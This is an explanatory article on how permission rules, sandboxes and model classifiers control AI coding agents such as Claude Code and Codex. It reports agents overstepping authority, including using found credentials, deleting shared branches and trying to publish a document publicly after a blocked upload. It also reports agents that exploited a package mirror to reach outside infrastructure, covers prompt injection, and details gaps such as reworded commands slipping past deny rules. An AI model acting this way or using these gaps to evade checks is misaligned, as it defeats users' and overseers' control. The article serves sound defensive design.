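# Location-based and content-based rules for controlling what AI agents do

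## Two questions a rule can ask about an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell that runs commands, an editor that changes files, or a browser. Programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work on a programmer's own machine, often with access to private files and passwords. They can work for hours without supervision. They can also delete a database or publish a confidential file, so developers add a check on what the model proposes before the computer does it.

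Developers disagree about what a rule should check. Some rules check only where an action takes effect, such as the folder, host or repository (a store of a project's files and their history). Others check what the data is, who may have it and whether the user wanted the action done. The choice affects how well a user can predict the agent's limits, which harms the rules fail to prevent, and how much ordinary work they block.

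### The path of a tool call

The model in an agent produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a command to run or the text to write to a particular file. Ordinary software around the model receives the call and either executes it or doesn't. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a rule can be checked against the call after the model has filled in the arguments and before the tool processes them. This timing matters because the arguments contain the path or host to examine, and a file may already be gone once the tool has run.

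A check can allow a call, block it, pause it until a person decides, or send it back with a reason so that the agent can try something else. When a call is blocked, the agent gets at most a bare error, as when the operating system refuses a network connection.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* distinguishes a refusal that gives a reason from a bare block. It documents a Codex feature in which a second model reviews requests that would otherwise wait for a person. After a refusal, the agent receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction not to reach the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews in the same turn.

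Several rules can match the same call, so a system also needs an order of precedence. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks "deny" rules, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches. So if an administrator denies every command of a cloud provider's tool, a narrower rule that allows one harmless command has no effect. Users can also add their own programs, called hooks, which run before these rules. A hook can refuse a call, but Anthropic notes that a hook's approval does not override a deny rule.

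### Where an action lands and what it carries

A *location-based rule* judges an action only by the place it touches (a path, host, account or repository). If the place stays the same, changing anything else, including the data or the user's request, can't change the verdict. For example, "The agent may write only inside the project folder" allows both an edit that fixes a bug and an edit that wipes out a month of work, because both are in the folder.

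A *content-based rule* is one whose verdict depends on what the data is, who may receive it and what the user authorised. The destination still matters, because it determines who will receive the data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces a setting in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It notes that the same upload can be routine or an exfiltration (sending data to someone who should not have it), depending on where the data goes. Because a content-based rule needs more than the destination, there are more facts that the check may lack or get wrong.

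Many permission systems also contain rules about the wording of a command. UT Austin's teaching slides *Permissions and sandboxing* give typical examples for Claude Code: it runs any command that begins with "git status", pauses at "git push", and refuses "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights. Strictly, these rules concern the type of action rather than its location, but for most purposes they belong with location-based rules because neither kind depends on what the data is or why the user might want it moved.

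### Code or a model

Code or a language model can apply either kind of rule, which makes four combinations. A rule is *code-enforced* if a fixed program or the operating system applies it, so that the same input always gets the same verdict. It is *model-judged* if a language model applies it after reading the action and its context.

A network allowlist is a location-based rule that code enforces. Someone lists the permitted hosts, and a program blocks outgoing connections to any others. Such a list is often part of a *sandbox*, an environment in which the operating system limits which files and network hosts a process can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex these limits also cover every program that the agent's commands start.

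A rule based only on location can also depend on a model's interpretation. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user describes trusted repositories, storage and domains in prose, and a model decides from that description whether a destination counts as "external". Anthropic recommends writing the entries as one would describe the infrastructure to a new engineer. Without them, the model relies on rough cues, and for example treats a host with "prod" in its name as a sensitive production system.

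Code can enforce a rule about content if the data carries a label. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, describes sensitivity labels on company files and a policy that identifies labelled files and stops Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, from summarising them. The remaining combination is a model that judges content, called a *permission classifier*. This separate model approves or blocks an agent's tool calls before they run, partly by comparing each call with what the user asked for.

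The usual terms blur these two questions, because they describe who decides but don't settle whether the rule concerns a place or its contents. Microsoft sorts defences into "deterministic" ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails, and "probabilistic" ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. It prefers deterministic defences but acknowledges that they aren't always available. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* draws the same contrast between a deterministic boundary and "everything probabilistic". In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) write that their model reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems.

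The UT Austin slides use another pair of terms, "boundary" for what the agent can touch and "approval" for when it must ask. This is yet another distinction, because either a person or a model may give the approval. Codex has separate settings for the sandbox, when the agent must ask, and who answers.

Informally, people call the two kinds of rule "boundary" and "judgment", where "boundary" suggests code guarding a place and "judgment" suggests a model weighing content. These terms leave out code that checks content and models that judge location. Someone who wants the same input to get the same verdict every time has a reason to prefer code, but not yet a reason to ignore content, since code can check labels. Believing that content matters also doesn't commit anyone to having a model judge it.

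### One commit, four checks

Suppose an agent has prepared a commit (a bundle of changes to a repository) that includes an internal planning document. The agent pushes (uploads) the commit to the team's private repository, which is ordinary work. Later it pushes the same commit to a public repository on the same hosting site, which lets anyone read the document. In the table, the hosting site is on the allowlist.

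| Check | Verdict rests on | Private push | Public push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network allowlist (code, place) | the host's name | allowed | allowed |
| Model asked whether the destination is "internal" (model, place) | a prose description of trusted places | allowed | blocked, if the model realises that the repository is public |
| Data label (code, content) | the label and the repository's readers | allowed | blocked, if the document has a label |
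| Permission classifier (model, content) | the command, what it carries and the user's request | allowed | blocked, if the model reads the situation correctly |

The allowlist treats the two pushes the same because they go to the same host. Removing the host would block both. An administrator could instead list individual repositories and leave out the public one. That would block the public push, but it would also block every harmless push to that repository, such as a spelling correction in a published manual, and it would still allow any content into the private one.

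The model that judges the destination may not be able to tell from a repository's address whether the repository is public. Claude Code's classifier assumes that a repository is private unless its host and name, or something the classifier can read in the conversation, indicate that it is public. A company may also own a public repository, so a carelessly worded description of trusted places could lead the model to check whether the company owns the repository instead of whether it is internal.

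A label makes the comparison simple. Let $A$ be the set of people who may read the document and $R$ the set of people who can read the repository. Code allows the push only if $R \subseteq A$, meaning everyone who can read the repository may read the document. The condition holds for the private repository, where $R$ is the team, and fails for the public one, where $R$ is everybody. The check requires no interpretation, but somebody must already have labelled the document, and the label must stay with the text when the agent copies it into a commit.

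The permission classifier doesn't need a label because a model can often tell a planning document from a published manual from context. Under Anthropic's default rules, Claude Code's classifier should block a push of confidential material to a repository known to be public, unless the material is part of that repository's own work. If nothing shows whether the repository is public, the classifier should not block the push for that reason alone and should apply its other rules.

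A classifier's decision can also depend on whether the user gave permission. If the user had asked to publish the document, a classifier could in principle allow the push, while the label check would refuse it until someone changed the label. However, Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve data exfiltration, so a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

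If the commit contains a live password instead of the planning document, the private push becomes harmful too, because everyone on the team can now read the password. The allowlist still lets the push through, and so does the model asked only about the destination. Anthropic's rules address this case by restricting content. They allow confidential material in a private repository, but never secrets. In a similar case from the company's log of internal incidents, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, which was trusted but was the wrong place for a login token.

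### Two rates of error

A check can go wrong in two directions. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and the *false negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless actions blocked}}{\text{all harmless actions}} \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{\text{dangerous actions allowed}}{\text{all dangerous actions}}$$

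Some developers instead report *recall*, which is one minus the false negative rate. In the original commit example, the allowlist that lets both pushes through produces a false negative. Removing the host from the list corrects that error but causes a false positive on the private push.

A false positive rate is easy to misread because it is a share of harmless calls, not of blocked calls. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 tool calls, 10 are dangerous, and a check has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. The check blocks 9 dangerous calls and about 100 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes, although it blocks only 1% of harmless calls. Both figures are accurate, so a developer or a critic can cite the more convenient one.

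Whether deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) counts as dangerous can depend on whether the user asked for it, so anyone who measures these rates must first decide what the user had authorised. A rule that ignores the user's request will get some of these cases wrong, however well its author chooses the locations it covers.

### Why an agent does harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

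An *overeager action* is meant to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent that understands the goal might use a credential it happened to find, or delete something in its way. Anthropic calls these actions tricky to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

In an *honest mistake*, the agent misjudges how far the effects of its action reach. For example, it may think a shared resource is a test copy, or that someone else's branch is its own. An overeager agent, by contrast, can have all its facts right and be wrong only about what it is permitted to do.

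*Prompt injection* is text planted in a page, file or tool result that redirects an agent from its user's task. According to Microsoft, it works because language models receive the user's instructions and the outside material as one combined input, and may treat a sentence in the material as an instruction. The planted text can be invisible to a human reader, such as white letters on a white page.

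Finally, *misalignment* means that the model pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic described the classifier, it wrote that it was not then seeing misalignment in practice, though it tests each model for it before release.

Any of the four causes could produce the public push. An overeager agent might try it after the private repository rejects the upload, as another way to get the document to a colleague. Anthropic reports a similar case in which its agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier stopped it. The agent might also believe that the public repository is private, obey a line planted in a file, or want the document out for reasons of its own. The command may be identical in all four cases, so a location-based rule treats them all the same. Anthropic also wants its classifier to block the action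 whatever the cause, although it tuned the classifier on overeager actions and honest mistakes, for which it had examples from its own testing.

The list leaves out the user, which matters for any check that relies on the user's wishes. Anthropic's article on containment divides the risks into misuse by the user (including carelessness), misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. If an attacker tricks a person into pasting harmful instructions into the agent, the action matches the request, so a classifier that compares the two detects no problem. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the agent's environment hold in that situation. A network rule blocks the upload whatever the intent, and a file boundary keeps the credentials out of reach. A label enforced by code should also work, provided someone had labelled the file, because the check doesn't depend on who made the request.

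## The case for fixed boundaries

People who favour location-based rules enforced in code assume that the model may be wrong. A network allowlist stops an upload to an attacker's server whether the agent misread the situation or obeyed a planted instruction, because the program enforcing the list checks only the hostname. A developer can therefore limit the damage without predicting which mistake the model will make.

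### How a sandbox confines a command

A sandbox confines the process (a running program) that the agent's software starts when the language model outputs a command. The sandbox doesn't confine the model itself, which only produces text. An ordinary process can write to the disk or open a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can restrict particular processes. If a process may write only inside the project folder, trying to change a file elsewhere returns an error and leaves the file as it was.

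Commands often start other commands. A build command may run a compiler, which may run further programs that never appear in the agent's tool call. The kernel applies the parent's restrictions to each of these child processes. Otherwise a confined command could escape its limits by starting an unconfined one. Because child processes inherit the restrictions, nobody has to work out beforehand which programs a command will start.

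Each operating system has its own tools for enforcing these boundaries. On Macs, both Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, a framework Apple builds into the system. On Linux, Codex combines three mechanisms, according to *Codex CLI Security Model*, a personal blog post by Vaughan (2026). Bubblewrap gives the process its own view of the file system, Landlock limits the files it can use, and seccomp limits the kinds of request it can make to the kernel.

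Network limits need an extra step because the kernel works with numerical addresses, while an allowlist contains names. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, Anthropic gives each command a separate network with no connection to the real one. Traffic can leave only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and checks each hostname against the allowed and denied domains. A database client that can't use the proxy can't connect even to a permitted host. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it allows or blocks a connection based only on the hostname, not the content the command sends.

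Codex has three sandbox modes. In "read-only" mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In "workspace-write", the default for local work, it can edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this mode keeps network access off unless the user enables it. "Danger-full-access" removes the file and network limits. A separate setting controls when the agent asks for approval. Under "on-request", it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under "never", it doesn't ask.

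OpenAI gives two reasons for this approach. Users no longer have to confirm every low-risk command, so they are less likely to grow tired of constant prompts. They also don't have to rely on the agent's intentions alone, because the limits hold whatever the agent intends.

The company applies stricter settings to its own staff. Describing its internal use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) says that administrators permit only the first two modes, so employees can't select full access. A managed network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Ordinary users can't override these requirements. The policy doesn't rely only on fixed limits, though, because a model reviews many of the requests to cross them.

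### Claude Code's sandbox and its deny rules

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes, but not the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files. Permission rules cover those tools. A secret file that shell commands can't read may therefore still be readable through the built-in tools. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for its staff and students, warns that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads.

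| | Codex sandbox | Claude Code sandbox | Claude Code deny rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | built-in file operations, commands and their child processes | shell commands and their child processes | nearly every tool, including file tools and the shell |
| What enforces it | the operating system | the operating system, with a proxy for hostnames | the Claude Code program |
| When it acts | while the command runs | while the command runs | before the tool runs |
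| Initial state | on in the default permissions mode | off until someone enables it | no effect until someone writes a rule |

By default, Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing and network access more tightly than reading. A sandboxed command can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added, and it cannot reach an outside host until someone approves it. But it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user denies access to them. Anthropic notes that file and network limits depend on each other, since a compromised agent could send out the keys it reads if there were no network limits, or alter the system to gain network access if there were no file limits.

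Under the order of precedence described above, Claude Code applies deny rules before the permission classifier evaluates a call, so the classifier can't approve an action that a deny rule forbids. According to Anthropic, deny rules also apply in the mode that skips permission prompts. Instructions in the user's prompt or a project file may influence what the model attempts, but they don't change what Claude Code allows.

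When a deny rule names a whole tool, Claude Code removes that tool from the model's context. A narrower rule, which forbids only some uses of a tool, leaves the tool in the context and blocks the calls that match the rule.

Narrow rules about shell commands are weaker than they look because they match the command's text, and the same program can run from a command worded differently. Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form the agent usually produces and isn't a security boundary around the program. Rules about file paths have a similar gap because they can't stop a script that opens the file itself. The sandbox closes both gaps for shell commands because the kernel acts on what the process does, so the boundary holds, as Anthropic puts it, "regardless of what the model chose to run".

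Users can install add-ons called mods, and on a machine with neither an organisation's managed settings nor a business login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. A user who installs the wrong mod can therefore undo a rule that the model can't get around by persuasion.

### From the reference monitor to the command gate

The idea is older than language models. In 1972 James Anderson wrote a study of computer security for the US Air Force that became the usual source for the *reference monitor*, a component that decides whether a program may perform each operation it requests. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of *complete mediation*, which requires every access to be checked this way. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), Bhattarai and Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory apply both ideas to agents.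 They treat the language model as an untrusted program and put the monitor outside it.

Their monitor, the *command gate*, starts with a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ of action types, such as "read document" or "send email". Each type has parameters, drawn from a type system $\mathcal{T}$. An authorisation function then gives a verdict on each proposed action:

$$\sigma : \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{T} \times \text{Context} \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

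The context includes who is using the system, what the session covers and which labels the data has. The model proposes an action by choosing a type and filling in its parameters. A policy checker with no language model in it then evaluates $\sigma$. If the verdict is "allow", trusted software turns the proposal into a real tool call, so for privileged tools the model never writes the call itself.

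The theorem is that if $\sigma$ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action outside $\mathcal{A}$, or any action for which $\sigma$ returns "deny". Correct implementation means that $\sigma$ is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action. The proof is that no action runs without a verdict from $\sigma$, and the model's text is not part of the program that computes the verdict, so the text can't change a "deny" to an "allow".

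The theorem follows directly from its assumptions, but it is still useful because it shows an engineer what to check. The model can't alter $\sigma$, but it supplies some of the arguments. After a refusal, the model can propose a different action, which runs if $\sigma$ allows it. The theorem guarantees only that the policy is enforced as written, including any gaps in it.

These assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Complete mediation fails if a developer relies on Claude Code's sandbox alone, because the file tools don't pass through it. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing, and it may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, with whatever approval the current mode requires. Administrators can turn both behaviours off, and the guarantee depends on their doing so.

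The model must also be unable to change the policy. If an agent could edit the file containing its permissions, its output would change $\sigma$ after all. Anthropic addresses this by denying sandboxed commands write access to Claude Code's settings files, even when those files are inside the project folder. A user who turns off file isolation loses this protection.

Correct implementation is harder still, because the software that enforces a boundary can have flaws. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents were working in a test environment without direct internet access. The agents could reach a mirror, a server that supplies copies of software packages. They used it to communicate with one another, exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in it and in other systems, and reached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face,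 a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to correctly implemented boundaries, but it shows how difficult correct implementation is when capable agents are searching for a way through.

Bhattarai and Vu distinguish *authorisation security*, which means that no forbidden action runs, from *overall safety*, which means that no harm results. They call deterministic boundaries necessary for authorisation security but not sufficient for safety. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email can send a harmful email, and the gate will let it through.

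Bhattarai and Vu also answer several objections, two of which matter for programming agents. One is that a finite list of actions is too restrictive. They reply that a developer can extend the list to cover any legitimate use, though it can't include unbounded, free-form execution. But programming agents depend on a shell, which provides that kind of execution. A sandbox suits them better than a strict command gate because it lets them run any command and restricts what the command can affect.

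The other objection, which the authors take most seriously, is that nobody can write a good gate, because no general method can decide whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe. They answer that the gate only has to enforce a policy that people have specified, and that blocking some legitimate work is acceptable. They propose a target of a false positive rate below 5% on representative tasks, with less than a 10% fall in task success, but they report no measurements of whether a real gate can meet it.

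In the theorem, the function $\sigma$ could check labels on data just as well as paths. In Bhattarai and Vu's own example, the gate stops an email that contains a confidential key because of the key's label. So the theorem supports code over models, but the preference for location needs a further reason, which is mostly practical. The kernel has the path whenever a process opens a file, and the proxy has the hostname whenever a command connects, so nobody has to classify the data first.

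### Why a probable verdict isn't enough

Bhattarai and Vu also argue that no amount of training can give a model the gate's guarantee. They reason that nothing in the combined input that makes prompt injection possible proves where a passage came from, because an attacker can imitate any marker of a trusted instruction. A model must therefore infer from the content whether to obey, and the attacker controls part of that content. They extend the argument to separate guard models that read the same mixed text.

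Bhattarai and Vu compare this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Filters that looked for suspicious words reduced the problem, but the lasting solution was to send commands and data to the database separately. This comparison supports their recommendation better than their second theorem does. The theorem is that, for any learned filter, some attacker-written text has a non-zero probability of fooling it. The proof is a sketch that largely assumes that every learned boundary can be crossed. Even if the theorem is right, it doesn't establish how large the probability is. They accept that training can reduce successful attacks and that some deployments may never suffer one.

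Their answer is that a small probability is still too large when an attacker can try again. They give the example of an attack that works 5% of the time, which is little comfort if a single success exposes credentials. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, fifty attempts give the attacker about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering $p$ a hundredfold reduces this to about 2.5%, which would be tolerable for many users but might not be for a bank. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, while one who repeats the same failed text may do much worse.

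The software developer Simon Willison made a similar objection in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), written the day Anthropic introduced its permission classifier. He was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted his programming agents to run by default in a sandbox that deterministically restricts files and network connections, which he trusted far more than auto mode.

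Willison also gave the example of a default rule in the classifier that lets an agent install the software packages a project already lists. That same morning, attackers had compromised LiteLLM, a package for connecting to language models, and he pointed out that the rule wouldn't protect a project that accepted any new version. A sandbox wouldn't recognise a bad package either, but it would limit which files the package's code could change and where it could send data, because the code would run as a child process.

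Willison's argument is strongest when read as a demand for verdicts that don't depend on text an attacker can influence, rather than for determinism alone. A developer can set a language model to choose its most probable output every time, which in principle makes it give the same verdict on the same input, but an attacker could still rewrite the input until the verdict changed. Rewriting a request has no effect on the network check as long as the hostname stays the same.

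### A list in the prompt and a filter outside the model

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares telling a model which tools it may use with removing the other tools. It studies the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents find and call tools on servers. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools for services such as payments, messaging and analytics, and wrote 200 tasks in which an agent with access to one kind of service came under pressure to use another. In some tasks the user named the forbidden operation, and in others the user implied it, led up to it with a harmless request or claimed special authority. In one task, a user told an analytics agent that he was the chief financial officer and wanted an urgent refund.

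Three small models attempted each task under three conditions. In the first, they had all the tools from both kinds of service and no guidance. In the second, the prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before sending it to the model, and also checked each call before passing it on. The percentages are the shares of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

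| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filter outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Lee and Lee cite the first column as the result of "prompt-only control", and Uppala writes in his abstract that models made these choices even when told not to. His methods section contradicts both descriptions: the models in that condition had no guidance. The column is therefore a baseline for models that hadn't been told about the limits. The study didn't test general rules in a prompt, such as "use only analytics tools".

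The zeros in the third column confirm only that the proxy worked, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The explicit list in the middle column helped every model, but by very different amounts, and no model followed it every time. Claims of authority remained the most effective kind of pressure on Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a forbidden tool in 22% of those tasks despite the list. Uppala set the models to give deterministic answers, so the violations weren't caused by chance in the output.

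These rates probably overstate how often a model would break the rule in ordinary use. Uppala designed the tasks so that a forbidden tool was often the most relevant one, and he required the model to call some tool, so it could not refuse. He later tested the models on 100 other requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, and let them choose not to call a tool. With only the list in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, the same as with the filter. The filter helped the weaker models more, raising Qwen's rate from 35% to 86% and Llama's from 13% to 29%.

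The filter didn't block any permitted call that the models attempted, and in a local test it added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request. Its effect on ordinary work was less clear. On 140 harmless requests, Llama succeeded slightly more often with the filter than with the list in the prompt (82.1% against 77.9%), while Qwen succeeded less often (48.6% against 60.7%). Uppala attributes these differences to the changed set of visible tools and warns against reading them as a drawback of the proxy. The zeros also depend on nobody having tampered with the tool registry or the system that establishes each agent's role.

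A filter of this kind controls which tools a model can use, but it doesn't examine what a permitted tool returns. Lee and Lee tested this difference in a system through which companies share data under contract. Protected data leaked in 56 of 219 adversarial trials when only the prompt protected it, and in 54 of 219 when a filter limited the available tools. In a separate test, they turned the contract's conditions into code that acted on the tool's output. Protected fields reached the model in none of 105 cases, compared with all 105 when the conditions were only in the prompt. That code enforced a rule about content and covered only the fields that someone had named, so the model still received the sensitive value in all seven cases where it was somewhere else.

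## The case for a model that judges content and intent

A fixed rule covers only what someone named in advance, such as a host, a folder or a field in a record. People who favour a model-judged check argue that much of what makes an agent's action right or wrong can't be named in advance. Examples are the commit pushed to two repositories and a deletion that only some users want.

A little counting makes the argument exact. Let $h_p$ be the number of harmless actions that an agent proposes at a place $p$, and $d_p$ the number of dangerous ones. A location-based rule has to give them all the same verdict, so it makes at least $\min(h_p, d_p)$ mistakes there. Over all places, it makes at least

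$$\sum_p \min(h_p, d_p)$$

Suppose an agent pushes to one repository 200 times in a month, and three of the pushes contain a password. A rule that allows pushes to the repository lets those three through, and a rule that blocks them also stops 197 ordinary pushes. An administrator can reduce the total number of errors by making the locations more specific, for example by listing repositories instead of hosts. But no location rule, however specific, can handle cases where the same command on the same branch is right for one user and wrong for another.

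A model that reads the command and the user's request has the information it needs to avoid the mistakes that a location-based rule can't. It can still misjudge that information, and Anthropic reported that the first version of its model let through 17% of a small set of real overeager actions. The case for a model therefore depends on whether its mistakes do less harm than the ones a location-based rule can't avoid.

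### What a list of places leaves out

A list of places doesn't record what the user authorised. Anthropic gives several examples adapted from its log of internal incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. In both cases the agent had a legitimate reason to be working where it was.

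Users also withdraw permission during a session. If someone tells Claude Code not to push until they have reviewed the changes, the classifier should block a push that its default rules would allow. The restriction holds until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent believes the review has happened. The classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at each check, so it can lose the restriction if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and removes the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

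Some actions cause harm somewhere other than the place they are sent. For example, an agent might commit a change that would make an automated build send a password to a new destination. Under Anthropic's default rules, the classifier should block that commit, even though it goes only to a permitted repository and nothing leaks until the build runs. The classifier should also block a comment whose text is a command to a deployment program, such as a bot that releases software when someone types a certain word. A rule that checks only the address of the discussion page can't distinguish that comment from any other on the page.

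Permission can depend on what the agent did earlier. The package-installation rule that Willison criticised applied only if the agent hadn't changed the project's list of packages during the session. The command, the folder and the package server would be the same either way.

### How auto mode reviews a tool call

Auto mode doesn't send every action to a model. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers, and fixed checks settle the first two.

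The first tier consists of tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions that match the user's permission rules. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command, because it would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, stay in force, but they can still let through a harmful argument that the rule's author didn't foresee. A separate setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands, which adds a delay to each command.

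The second tier is file edits inside the working directory. Claude Code allows them without review because a developer can inspect them later through version control. It makes an exception for protected paths, such as the repository's internal records, shell startup scripts and most of Claude Code's own configuration. Edits to these files go to the classifier even if an allow rule matches.

This arrangement leaves a gap in the classifier's coverage. One of its default rules forbids disabling a test that guards a security feature, but an ordinary edit to a test file falls in the second tier and takes effect without review. The classifier can catch the edit only afterwards, for instance when the agent tries to commit it.

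Nearly everything else belongs to the third tier and goes to the classifier. This includes most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files outside the project, and starting a subagent, which is another agent that does part of the work. Within a subagent, the parent agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so any task would appear to have the user's authority. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's real request. It also reviews the subagent's actions as they happen, and the subagent's work and report at the end.

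The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from read-only ones) and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. Claude Code withholds tool results, where planted instructions tend to appear, and the agent's own prose, which might sway the classifier's decision. So a check described as judging content often has to infer the content from a file's name or the text of a command.

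Claude Code supplies some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a repository, it runs a status check and gives the classifier the result. According to Anthropic, it also checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. The classifier may have to block a command if a fact is still missing. For example, if an agent tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the value came from output that the classifier wasn't given, the classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the path or the user names it.

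Anthropic first built the classifier to work in two stages. In the first, the model is told to err towards blocking and answers yes or no with a single token (a unit of text), without reasoning. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model gets the same input with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding. Because the rest of the input is unchanged, the model can reuse most of the earlier computation.

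The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked. It reduces mistaken blocks, but it can't stop dangerous actions that the first stage allowed, and it may allow some that the first stage blocked. This is why Anthropic made the first stage overcautious.

The classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, though in many sessions Anthropic's server reviews the actions as part of the session's model requests. If the review produces no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

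After a refusal, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. Anthropic says that in most sessions the reason is the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", and not a written explanation. In Anthropic's original description of the system, the refusal also included an instruction to find a safer path and not try to get around the block. A mistaken refusal therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

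After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. Anthropic originally ended unattended sessions at this point, but now the refused action doesn't run and the agent continues working.

### Which rule takes precedence

The classifier's rules are sentences in ordinary English. They apply only to actions that Claude Code's code-enforced rules haven't already settled, and Anthropic gives them a fixed order of precedence:

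1. A *hard-deny* rule blocks an action whatever the user has said. The built-in hard-deny rule forbids data exfiltration.
2. A *soft-deny* rule blocks an action unless an exception or the user's explicit request overrides it. The built-in ones cover production deployments and force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared branch.
3. An *exception* lifts a soft denial in a routine case. A company might allow deployments to its staging environment, a rehearsal copy of its service, because that environment is separate from production and resets every night.
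4. *Explicit user intent* lifts any soft denial that remains, provided the user's message specifically describes the action the agent is about to take.

The last condition is strict. The built-in rule on destructive git commands, quoted in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, requires the user to name both the operation and its target. A request to clean up a repository therefore doesn't authorise a force push. "Force-push this branch" does authorise one, but "you can force-push" doesn't, because it names no branch. An approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing permission.

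When a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the agent can list the branches without review because listing changes nothing. The command to delete branches from the server goes to the classifier, where it matches the soft-deny rule on destructive git commands. The classifier should refuse it, because no exception applies and the user named neither the server nor any particular branch. If the agent then asks the user, who tells it to delete two named branches from the server, the classifier should allow those two deletions because the user has now authorised them.

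The weakness of this scheme is that it relies heavily on interpreting one message. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier lacked context about the environment.

The order also gives organisations less control than it might suggest. Claude Code combines a company's rules with each developer's own, and a developer's exception can override the company's soft denial. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic directs administrators to deny rules enforced in code. The classifier also ignores any rule settings stored in the project folder, because whoever wrote the repository could otherwise supply exceptions to the agent that opens it. An administrator can also weaken the rules by accident. A new list replaces the built-in rules of that kind, even the one against exfiltration, unless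 it contains a marker that includes the defaults.

### Secrets, personal data and confidential material

The clearest example of what a location-based rule would have to leave out is the kind of data being sent. The classifier's rules divide sensitive content into secrets (such as passwords and access keys), personal or entrusted data (such as customers' details), and confidential material (such as an internal plan). A destination that is acceptable for one of these may be wrong for another.

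| Content | Private repository | Repository known to be public |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | privacy alone doesn't make it acceptable | blocked |
| Personal or entrusted data | privacy alone doesn't make it acceptable | blocked, with an exception for repositories of someone's own configuration files |
| Confidential material | acceptable | blocked, unless it is part of that repository's own work |

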